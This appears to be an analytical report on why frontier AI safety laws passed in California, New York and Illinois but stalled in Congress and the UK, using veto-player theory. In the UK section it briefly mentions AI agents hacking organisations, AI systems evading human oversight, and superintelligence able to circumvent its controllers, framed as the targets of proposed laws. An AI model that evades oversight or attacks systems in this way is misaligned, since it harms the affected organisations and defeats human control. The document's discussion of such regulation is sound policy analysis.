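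The preemption clause makes it even harder to win enough votes. Trahan's floor should keep the support of more Democrats, but it gives up much of what Cruz and Obernolte wanted from a federal law. On 4 December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that lawmakers had still not agreed whether federal rules should override state rules.

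## State frontier AI laws and federal attempts to override them

California enacted a frontier AI law in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026, while Congress passed none. Like the federal government, each state has two legislative chambers and a chief executive with a veto. But a simple majority of members can pass an ordinary bill in each chamber, and Democrats controlled both chambers and the governor's office in all three states. Even so, California's governor vetoed his party's first frontier AI bill.

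### California's first bill, SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. According to the legislature's summary, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047*, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely before training it. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling "critical harm", such as mass casualties. Independent auditors would have checked each developer's compliance every year from 2026. A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved changes to the definition of a covered model.

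Legislators had softened the bill before it reached the governor. An early version banned the release of a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it *could* cause critical harm, while the final version banned release only if there was an unreasonable risk that it *would*. The early version also made developers certify their compliance to a new state division under penalty of perjury. Legislators removed the division and the perjury clause, though they moved the first audits up from 2028 to 2026.

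The bill still lost some support. The state Senate first passed it 32 to 1 in May 2024, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. In late August, the Assembly passed the amended text 48 to 16 and the Senate accepted it 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and accepted that the state might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a risky setting. He wanted rules based on evidence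 of what AI systems could do.

California's legislature can override a veto with the votes of two-thirds of the members of each chamber, which means 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. Thirty senators had voted for the bill, which would have been enough, but only 48 Assembly members had, six fewer than needed.

### The expert group and SB 53

Newsom then asked a group of experts to report on how to regulate frontier models. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The final report came out in June 2025. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains how the next bill drew on the report.

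The experts emphasized transparency most. They pointed out that tobacco companies had hidden what they knew about smoking and lung cancer, and argued that AI developers likewise know more about their models' risks than anyone else. They recommended that developers report serious incidents and that users be able to report them voluntarily. They also warned against relying on a single threshold to decide which models to regulate.

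Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025 without waiting for the experts' report, and the Senate passed it by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May, three weeks before the report came out. He amended the bill in July. The Assembly passed it by 59 to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate accepted the final text by 29 to 8 the next day. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after his veto.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
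|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Over 10^26 operations, with more duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write one before training and keep to it | Publish one and keep to it |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban, but developers must publish a report on each new model |
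| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to the relevant authorities within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None |
| Cloud companies | Must check customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model | No duties |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeat offences | $1 million |

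According to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, SB 53 took less than nine months to win seven favourable committee votes and three floor votes and reach Newsom. The FRONTIER Act in Congress went to only two House committees and had not reached a floor vote more than four months later. The number of stages is therefore a poor explanation for why California moved faster than Congress. Agreement among the people in charge mattered more. A deadline also helped, as the Assembly suspended three procedural rules in September to pass SB 53 before the legislature adjourned.

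### What the veto changed

SB 1047 would have required developers to prevent certain harms, whereas SB 53 mainly requires them to publish how they manage the risk of such harms and to do what they have said. It sets no standard for how safe a model must be. The Assembly committee called this "a very light-touch approach".

Part of this change followed from the veto, after which Wiener did not bring back the shutdown requirement, the ban on releasing dangerous models or the new regulator. The legislature made further cuts between July and September 2025. It dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million, and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. It also let developers keep their assessments of risks from internal use confidential, though they must send summaries to the state.

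The committee attributed these later cuts to the concerns of the bill's opponents, who included several technology trade associations. (Anthropic supported the bill.) Legislators may also have been trying to avoid a second veto, so it is unclear how many of the cuts were due to Newsom. By the final vote, the bill had enough support in both chambers to override a veto.

Newsom's stated objections are an imperfect guide to what he would accept. He had complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, yet he signed SB 53, which kept the same computing threshold and placed its heaviest duties on fewer companies. He seems to have objected more to how strict the duties were than to which models were covered. In the bargaining models, uncertainty about the other side's minimum terms lengthens a negotiation. Wiener learned from the veto that SB 1047 was too strict for Newsom, but a sponsor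 who took the veto message literally might have drafted a broader bill and lost again.

The veto delayed a California law by a year. The expert group probably added little to the delay, since SB 53 moved through the Senate while the experts were still writing. The legislature's calendar mattered more. Its session had ended before the veto, so a new bill had to wait for the next session, which opened in December, and then go through every stage again. The delay was only partly structural, because the calendar would hold up any vetoed bill, but a governor with different views would have signed SB 1047.

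### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its frontier bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December (Mondaq, *March 2026*, 2026). The gap was so long because the legislature can take the rest of the year to send bills to the governor, which leaves months for private bargaining.

New York governors often sign a bill after legislative leaders promise to pass agreed changes, called chapter amendments, early in the next session. Hochul did this with the RAISE Act. The bill that passed in June would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The agreed version removed the ban, reduced the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and, like California's law, relied on published safety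 plans and incident reports. It kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California. The legislature passed the changes in 2026.

Hochul and Newsom obtained similar concessions by different means. Newsom vetoed a whole bill, so its sponsor had to start again. Hochul could immediately offer legislators a weaker law and threaten a veto if they refused, which gave her some of the agenda setter's power as well as a veto. The delay was therefore about six months in New York, compared with a year in California.

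In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker supported the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, from the start. The state Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5 on 22 May 2026, according to *Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements* (2026). The House approved it unanimously five days later, and Pritzker announced the same day that he would sign it, as Varona (2026) reported in *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*. He signed it on 6 July. At the signing, he said that Congress and the president should have passed a similar law but had so far been unwilling, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

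| Bill | Final legislative vote | Governor's decision | Change the governor obtained after that vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | 29 August 2024 | Veto, 29 September 2024 | No law that year |
| New York RAISE Act | June 2025 | Signature, 19 December 2025 | No ban on release, lower fines |
| California SB 53 | 13 September 2025 | Signature, 29 September 2025 | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | 27 May 2026 | Signature, 6 July 2026 | None |

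Most of the duties in the Illinois law come from the other two laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety plan, update it every year, report on new models before releasing them and tell the state about safety incidents. Illinois also became the first state to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

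Illinois's frontier AI safety law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers do not need a safety plan or an audit until a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Illinois adopted audits in SB 315 ten months after California dropped them from SB 53. In the earlier example, a modest law made a stricter one harder to pass. California's law did not have this effect in Illinois, because legislators there were comparing SB 315 with having no state law. With fifty legislatures, supporters of strict rules have many chances to propose them in a state that has no weaker law in place.

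### Utah's HB 286 and the White House memo

In Utah, a Republican state, Republican Representative Doug Fiefia sponsored HB 286, a frontier AI bill with the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill would have required the largest developers to publish a safety plan, report incidents within 15 days and, if they ran a popular chatbot that children were likely to use, publish a child protection plan.

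A Utah House committee approved HB 286 by 8 votes to 0 on 27 January 2026, with two members absent or not voting (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent Utah's legislature a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which said that the administration was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". The memo gave no legal argument and suggested no amendments. The bill never received a floor vote, and on 6 March the House filed it with the bills that had not passed (BillTrack50).

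The bill never left the House. Some accounts say it died in the state Senate, probably because the White House addressed the memo to the Senate majority leader. The list of actions in PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* shows that the House "circled" the bill, holding it on the calendar without a vote, on 5 February, a week before the date on the memo. This complicates the usual story that the memo killed the bill. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) gives a different order, placing the memo a few days before the House majority leader moved to circle the bill.

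The memo therefore cannot be why the House first set the bill aside, though it may be why the House never took it up again. Before sending the memo, federal officials had privately urged Fiefia to abandon the bill, according to PYMNTS, so White House pressure may have begun before 5 February.

The White House had no vote or veto over the Utah bill, so it could only influence people with power there, above all the House leaders who controlled the calendar. Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood the administration's concerns about a state making rules that touched on national security. He also promised to proceed with another of Fiefia's bills, on chatbots that imitate friends or romantic partners, as Cabrera (2026) reported in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*. Utah's Republicans were still willing to regulate AI, but not frontier models once the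 White House objected.

A similar memo would probably have had little effect in California or Illinois. Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump's AI 'framework' order* (2026) found that legislators who supported the administration were more likely to take its threats seriously. An outsider like the administration is an informal veto player only where the formal veto players want to please it, so counting only those named in the constitution will miss it.

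The dispute does not appear to have hurt Fiefia politically. In June he defeated a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote. According to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he now says he withdrew HB 286, and he plans to reintroduce it next session.

### The moratorium of 2025

The first serious federal attempt to stop state AI laws came in a budget bill. In May 2025 the US House passed the One Big Beautiful Bill, a large package of the president's priorities, by a single vote. It included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI regulation. Republicans put the ban there because a process called reconciliation exempts budget bills from the Senate's 60-vote rule. They held 53 Senate seats, so they could have passed it without Democratic votes.

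Reconciliation also limits what a bill can contain. Under the Senate's Byrd rule, any senator can challenge a provision that has only an incidental effect on the budget, and keeping the provision then takes 60 votes. Senate Republicans therefore made the ban a condition of federal funding. States would have had to stop regulating AI to receive a share of $500 million in new broadband grants. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* explains that a state that took the new money would also have risked losing its share of an existing $42.5 billion programme.

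This condition put the most pressure on states with small budgets and large rural populations, while the states most likely to regulate AI could most easily refuse it. Montana's share of the existing programme was worth 22% of its state budget, compared with 0.3% for New York.

Republicans as well as Democrats opposed the ban. Dozens of Republican governors and state attorneys general objected, as did the conservative House Freedom Caucus. To win over Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiators shortened the ban from ten years to five and tried to exempt laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's voice or likeness. But even an exempted law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, so courts might have had to decide whether the exemptions had any effect. Blackburn withdrew her support for the compromise.

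On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The opposition was smaller than that margin suggests. If all 47 Democrats voted to remove the ban, they needed only four Republicans to join them, and five had already objected or expressed concern. Once the ban was sure to lose, its supporters gained nothing by voting to keep it. Even Ted Cruz, whose committee had written the Senate version, voted to remove it.

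The episode is a useful test of the 60-vote rule because the ban needed only a simple majority. It still failed, so lowering the threshold was not enough. The lower threshold also meant that a simple majority could remove the ban as easily as pass it. Using the budget process may also have lost the ban some votes. A federal safety standard would probably have broken the Byrd rule, so supporters could not offer one in exchange for overriding the states.

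Republican leaders tried again in November 2025 to block states from enforcing AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to add a ban to the annual defence bill but left it out after objections from both parties. The 2026 proposals instead combined a federal standard with limits on the states, as in the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause. These have not passed either.

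The institutions that have kept Congress from passing frontier safety rules can also protect state rules. A bill to override state laws has to pass both chambers, and outside the budget process it needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. In July 2025, however, most senators opposed a proposed ban on state AI laws, so those laws would have survived even without the filibuster.

### The executive order of December 2025

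After the administration failed to get Congress to override state AI laws, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. According to Mondaq, the order does not itself override any state law. It directed the attorney general to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The Commerce Department was to list the laws it considered "onerous" and withhold some broadband money, estimated at $21 billion, from states that had them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was to explain when that law overrides state rules on AI.

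The Justice Department formed its task force in January 2026 and joined its first case in April, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI had sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI systems used for sensitive decisions, such as hiring. The Justice Department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes between racial groups or the sexes but permitted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. This argument would help little against SB 53 or the Illinois law, which deal with catastrophic risks.

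Colorado replaced its law in May, before any court had ruled. The new version relies mainly on notifying people, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, says the change removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits probably increased the pressure on Colorado, but the state had already postponed the original law once by the time Trump signed his order, so some change was likely anyway.

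The FTC voted on 1 July to seek comments on a draft statement arguing that a law like Colorado's gives way to federal law wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law. By the end of November, no court had decided whether the FTC or the task force was right, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

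The administration's legal position looks weak on the main point. Under the US constitution, federal law overrides state law, but a president's policy is not federal law unless Congress has passed it or given an agency the power to make it. Some supporters of preemption accept this, including Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which backed the 2025 moratorium. He said that the authority ultimately lies with Congress (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026)). The administration also has less room to withhold broadband money than the order implies, because Congress created the programme and set its terms.

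In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the order. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI law even though a trade association had asked him to veto it, and Illinois passed its frontier law a few weeks later.

A private lawsuit may be a greater danger to the frontier laws. Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, is challenging a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The company argues that the requirement violates the First Amendment by compelling speech. A lower court refused to suspend the law, and the company appealed. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for the company could undermine the reporting duties in California, New York and Illinois. SB 53 relies on disclosure, which made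 the bill easier for Newsom to accept but more exposed to this kind of challenge. A divided Congress helps protect state laws from federal legislation but not from lawsuits, because a court can strike down a law without any legislature's consent.

### Do state laws make a federal law more or less likely?

State laws partly make up for federal delay because they affect AI development well beyond state borders. A developer is unlikely to build a separate model for California, and Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three frontier laws are similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice. States can also test different rules that Congress can copy. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows the one in SB 53, including its thresholds for casualties and damage.

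State laws also give AI companies a reason to want a federal law. Without state laws, a company that dislikes regulation can hope that Congress does nothing. Once several states have different rules, the company may accept some federal duties in exchange for a single national set.

Critics of state AI laws argue that the differences between them are costly and become harder to remove over time. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, argues that inconsistent rules are especially hard on small companies and may drive some services out of certain states. Broadband Breakfast reports that CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, warned in May 2026 that federal preemption becomes harder the longer Congress waits, because state laws keep diverging.

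The point about small companies barely applies to frontier laws, which place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Most of the 131 laws concern other subjects, such as deepfakes, and only a few states have regulated frontier models. CCIA also estimates that preemption would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off by 2035, almost entirely through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. That estimate depends on the association's own assumptions.

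Jung's argument is stronger, and the spatial model helps to explain why. Before states passed laws, the status quo was 0 on the earlier strictness scale, and even a reluctant legislator might have preferred a weak federal law to nothing. If state laws now amount to a 3 nationwide, a federal law at 2 that replaced them would loosen the rules, so people who want strict rules would oppose it. A law at 4 would tighten them, and a president who wants almost no regulation would veto it. State action may therefore have moved the status quo from an extreme position, where a federal law was possible, into the gridlock region.

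This matters more because state laws leave large gaps that a federal law could fill. None of the three state laws lets the state order a dangerous model off the market, a power the FRONTIER Act would give the commerce secretary. Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He and 202 other state lawmakers from 42 states still signed a letter in June against a three-year freeze on state AI laws.

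More states may soon have frontier AI laws. In the November 2026 elections, Democrats took full control of six more state governments, and Lau and colleagues suggest that states may now move faster than Congress. Each new state law would reduce the harm from federal delay, but it would also give that state's members of Congress a reason to reject a federal law that overrides it.

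## The United Kingdom's unpassed frontier AI law

Labour won the British general election of July 2024 with 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons. Its manifesto had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). More than two years later, the government had not introduced a bill to keep that promise.

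A frontier AI law should have been fairly easy to pass. A government with a Commons majority can get almost any bill through Parliament if its own MPs support it. The unelected House of Lords can propose changes and delay a bill, but the Commons can usually override it after about a year. By convention, the Lords does not vote down bills that carry out a manifesto promise. This is why Tsebelis counts only one veto player in Britain. The government still had firm control in June 2026, when the Commons rejected an opposition clause on digital sovereignty by 255 votes to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

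If the number of veto players were the main cause of delay, Britain should have been among the first countries to pass a frontier AI law. Britain's case is consistent with Tsebelis's argument, which is that many veto players make change difficult and doesn't imply that having only one makes change likely. A single veto player who is content with the status quo will keep it, but British ministers said repeatedly that they wanted to change it.

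### Promises and postponements since 2024

In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its programme for the session of Parliament, the government promised to seek legislation on the developers of the most powerful AI models, but it named no bill. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had said that Labour would replace voluntary codes with a law requiring frontier companies to release their safety data, according to PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*. Officials under Prime Minister Keir Starmer also worked on compulsory testing of models before release, but the work produced no law.

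Ministers then decided to wait for a "comprehensive" AI bill, which was not expected before the middle of 2026, according to SEC Newgate's *Fake bridge, real consequences*. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* reported that by September 2025 the government had not even published a consultation.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Labour wins the election, and the King's Speech promises legislation |
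| June 2025 | The government repeats its promise at London Tech Week |
| September 2025 | Liz Kendall replaces Kyle as technology secretary |
| May 2026 | A new session of Parliament opens without a frontier AI bill |
| July 2026 | Andy Burnham replaces Starmer and abolishes the technology department |
| 12 October 2026 | The AI minister promises to legislate "wherever necessary" |
| 6 December 2026 | The business secretary argues against making testing compulsory |

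The next King's Speech is unlikely before late 2027, according to Mondaq. A bill need not wait for it, because governments can introduce bills that were not in a King's Speech.

### The AI clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

After AI agents hacked several organisations in the summer of 2026, ministers responded through a bill already in Parliament, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It updates the security rules for essential services such as hospitals and utilities, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. The organisations covered would have to report a significant incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

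Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, set out the government's plans on 12 October. The official summary, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), was more cautious than his promise to legislate. It said the government would "explore" strengthening the bill against loss of control, in which AI systems evade human oversight, and would look at how to report near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, timetable or duty on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

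A week later, on 19 October, the government proposed an amendment that would give it a new power. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment would help the government find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from happening again, with detailed regulations to follow after consultation.

People disagree about how far this power reaches. In the narrow reading, which Miller gives in *Cyber security*, the government can gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Miller complains that reporting near misses would remain voluntary. His company monitors AI agents, so he has an interest in stricter rules. The Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister in the Commons for an example of what the clause would cover, and he said he might have to write to her.

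Elle Smith (2026) gives the broad reading in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. She argues that if an energy company relied on a foreign AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. The government could then inspect the developer, require it to test its models and penalise it for refusing. The regulations will largely settle which reading is right, so Parliament may pass the clause before anyone knows what it requires of a frontier developer. The EU's AI Act left similar gaps for standards and codes to fill.

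The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December. By then it had been in Parliament for nearly 13 months, since its introduction on 12 November 2025 (UK government, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*). California's SB 53 took less than nine months. Part of the difference comes from the parliamentary calendar. The bill had not passed when the session ended in April 2026, so the government had to carry it over to the next one (Osborne Clarke, *Cyber security*, 2026). The promised frontier bill never began this process, which can take more than a year even with the government's full support.

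### Proposals for stronger powers

Members of the Lords wanted the Cyber Bill to go further. An amendment list published by the UK Parliament includes a proposal to let the AI Security Institute set standards, inspect and enforce. The institute is the government body that tests frontier models, but it has no legal power to demand access to them. Other peers wanted ministers to be able to order, as a last resort, the shutdown of an AI system or data centre that posed a catastrophic risk to critical infrastructure, national security or human life. MPs had earlier proposed something similar in *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

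The government rejected the shutdown power. The Cabinet Office argued that Britain could not "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop people from developing or misusing a system elsewhere, according to Mondaq (2026). This is a fair objection to shutdown as a way of controlling AI worldwide, but it is less convincing if the aim is to disconnect a dangerous system from a British power grid.

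The most ambitious proposal is the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in early September 2026. The bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or circumvent the authorities responsible for controlling it. It would ban anyone from developing, deploying or operating such a system, and would let ministers monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that might help someone build one.

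Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, meaning that an MP outside the government proposed it. The Commons debates these bills on only a few Fridays in each session, and a single MP can stop any bill it does not reach by calling out "object". Sobel's bill was scheduled for its second reading, the first debate on its principles, on 13 November. Mondaq described it as unlikely to get much further without the government's backing.

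On 18 November a Commons committee called for an AI safety law and a regulator. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses, has also called for an AI bill. Committees can put public pressure on ministers but cannot force them to legislate.

| Proposal | Powers it would create | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Promised frontier AI bill | Binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, with no published details | Never introduced |
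| AI clause in the Cyber Bill | Gathering information after incidents in which people lose control of an AI agent, and possibly more through later regulations | Bill due back in the Lords on 7 December |
| Lords amendment on the AI Security Institute | Standards, inspection and enforcement by the institute | Proposed in September |
| Shutdown amendments | Last-resort orders to switch off AI systems or data centres | Rejected by the government |
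| Superintelligence bill | A ban on superintelligence and controls on its precursors | Introduced, without government support |
| Committee report of 18 November | None, but it recommends a law and a regulator | Published |

In these debates the House of Lords pressed for stricter rules than the government wanted. It did so again in March 2026, when peers voted 203 to 148 to make it an offence to supply a chatbot that promotes terrorism (de Wolfe, *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots*). The government opposed that amendment and instead obtained a broad power to change the online safety law by regulation. The Lords can delay a government, but there is little sign that fear of the Lords kept ministers from proposing a frontier AI law.

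### Changes of minister, leader and department

Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as soon as he took office. The AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, and a new business department took over much of the rest, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. Matt Clifford, who had advised the government on AI, called the decision "a big mistake" that would waste valuable time, up to six months by industry estimates.

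The reorganisation came too late to explain most of the delay, since Labour had already been in power for two years. Kyle was technology secretary for 14 months of that time, without a change of prime minister or department, and he did not publish a consultation.

The Cyber Bill lost its department halfway through its passage. The culture department took it over and proposed 64 government amendments, according to Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK*. The change may have slowed the bill, but it did not stop it. A prime minister who wanted a frontier AI bill could presumably have moved it to another department too.

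Burnham's first week also suggests how quickly a British government can act. As well as abolishing the department, he cancelled a national digital identity scheme that Starmer had been introducing (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). The theory predicts rapid changes like these where there is only one veto player.

### The dispute over copyright

Copyright better explains the first postponement. In 2025 the two houses sent the Data (Use and Access) Bill back and forth, mainly over AI and copyright, until the Lords gave way in June. A comprehensive AI bill would have reopened that dispute, because artists and AI companies wanted opposite things. Ministers had originally promised a law for a handful of developers, and broadening it made the negotiation much larger.

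The government could have avoided this by introducing a short bill on frontier safety alone, as Obernolte and Trahan did when they split their package in Congress. Copyright made a comprehensive bill difficult, but it does not explain why the government insisted on one.

Narayan has since used copyright as a reason for having no bill at all. He told a party conference audience that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, and that the country also lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

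The lawyer John Buyers told her that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer can train a model on licensed material or its own, and one that copies without permission risks a civil lawsuit, not a ban. Copyright law also has little effect on models trained abroad. Getty Images, a picture agency, had to drop its claim that the developer Stability AI broke British copyright law in training a model, because it had no evidence the training took place in the UK. The models that worry ministers most are American and Chinese, so Narayan's argument does not cover most of the risk.

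### Investment and access to American models

The government wants AI companies to invest, but that is weak evidence that fear of losing investment stopped a safety law. On 28 October the government offered data centres faster grid connections if they met conditions on matters such as energy costs, local jobs and security, according to Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026). Microsoft withdrew from a planned £2 billion data centre in Essex that autumn, reportedly because the site might not have enough power until the 2030s. A data centre can also run models for British customers whether or not the models' developers have to publish safety plans.

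Ministers have been more open about their fear of losing access to the models themselves. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal requirement for independent testing, saying Britain might lose access to frontier models. He said having "no one to regulate" would be as bad as having all the companies and no rules, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. He also argued that no single country could legislate for technology developed mainly in the United States and China.

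Reynolds has a point about dependence. The Trump administration temporarily blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining frontier models, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Narayan announced in October that the AI Security Institute had resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic also chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the institute before release.

However, Britain lost this access while it was relying on voluntary cooperation. Avoiding legislation evidently did not guarantee access, although a compulsory law might have made matters worse. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The EU has a binding AI law and Britain does not, so the difference of four percentage points is a rough estimate of the additional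 share of releases that companies might delay or withhold under stricter rules. That estimate may be too high, because the EU's other digital rules also differ from Britain's.

The argument about access is also much stronger against compulsory testing than against the law Labour first promised. Kyle wanted companies to release their safety data. California's SB 53 already imposes similar duties on the largest developers, and they have not withdrawn their models from the state. A British law like it would require little more of them. Reynolds's argument could therefore justify a weak law, but it does not explain why the UK has not passed one.

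### How much the government wanted a law

The simplest explanation is that a frontier AI law was never important enough to either prime minister. A Labour contributor to LabourList who supported a law blamed "competing priorities". Burnham took office focused on the cost of living and social care, and The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times describing AI as "largely peripheral" for him at first.

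Ministers also seem to have been unsure what they wanted. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reports that in early September 2026 ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. That autumn they rejected the shutdown power. These positions could reflect a dispute between departments, or ministers may have been making up their minds. Breese describes a government "struggling to agree", but does not say which ministers were on which side.

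Burnham's priorities had changed by 30 November, when he told MPs that the world was at a "tipping point", according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He set up a Cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair. He also asked companies to be open about risks and offered them independent evaluations by the institute, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. His main proposal was an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. That would require many governments to agree, whereas one party could pass a domestic law by itself.

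### Counting informal veto players

A defender of the theory could reply that Britain has more veto players than its constitution suggests. Government departments might block a bill before it reaches Parliament, and the US government might block it by threatening to withhold access to American models. The White House may have had that kind of influence over Utah's frontier bill.

This reply makes the theory impossible to test if the only evidence for a veto is that no law passed. A defender of the theory could then explain any bill's failure by assuming an informal veto player, perhaps in the Treasury, an American company or the White House, and any law's passage by assuming there was none.

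To make the claim testable, its defenders have to name the veto player before they know the result, and show separately what it wanted and how it could enforce its wishes. They should also say which laws it would allow. The claim is wrong if the government passes a law that the supposed veto player opposed, or if that player's opposition ends and there is still no law for reasons unrelated to any other veto.

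Departments do badly on this test. Ministers collectively decide which bills get time in Parliament, so a department that opposes a bill can obstruct it. But the prime minister appoints those ministers and can overrule or dismiss them, and Burnham abolished a department in his first week. A department can therefore block a bill only if the prime minister doesn't want the law enough to overrule it.

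The United States is a more plausible candidate because Burnham cannot dismiss its president and it has already shown it can cut off the institute's access. The timing fits less well. Labour made its promise while Biden was president, and his administration favoured more oversight of AI, yet Labour published no bill in the six months before Trump took office. That delay proves little, since a new government has many bills to prepare. Reynolds also spoke only of a risk of losing access and did not say that Washington had threatened to withdraw it.

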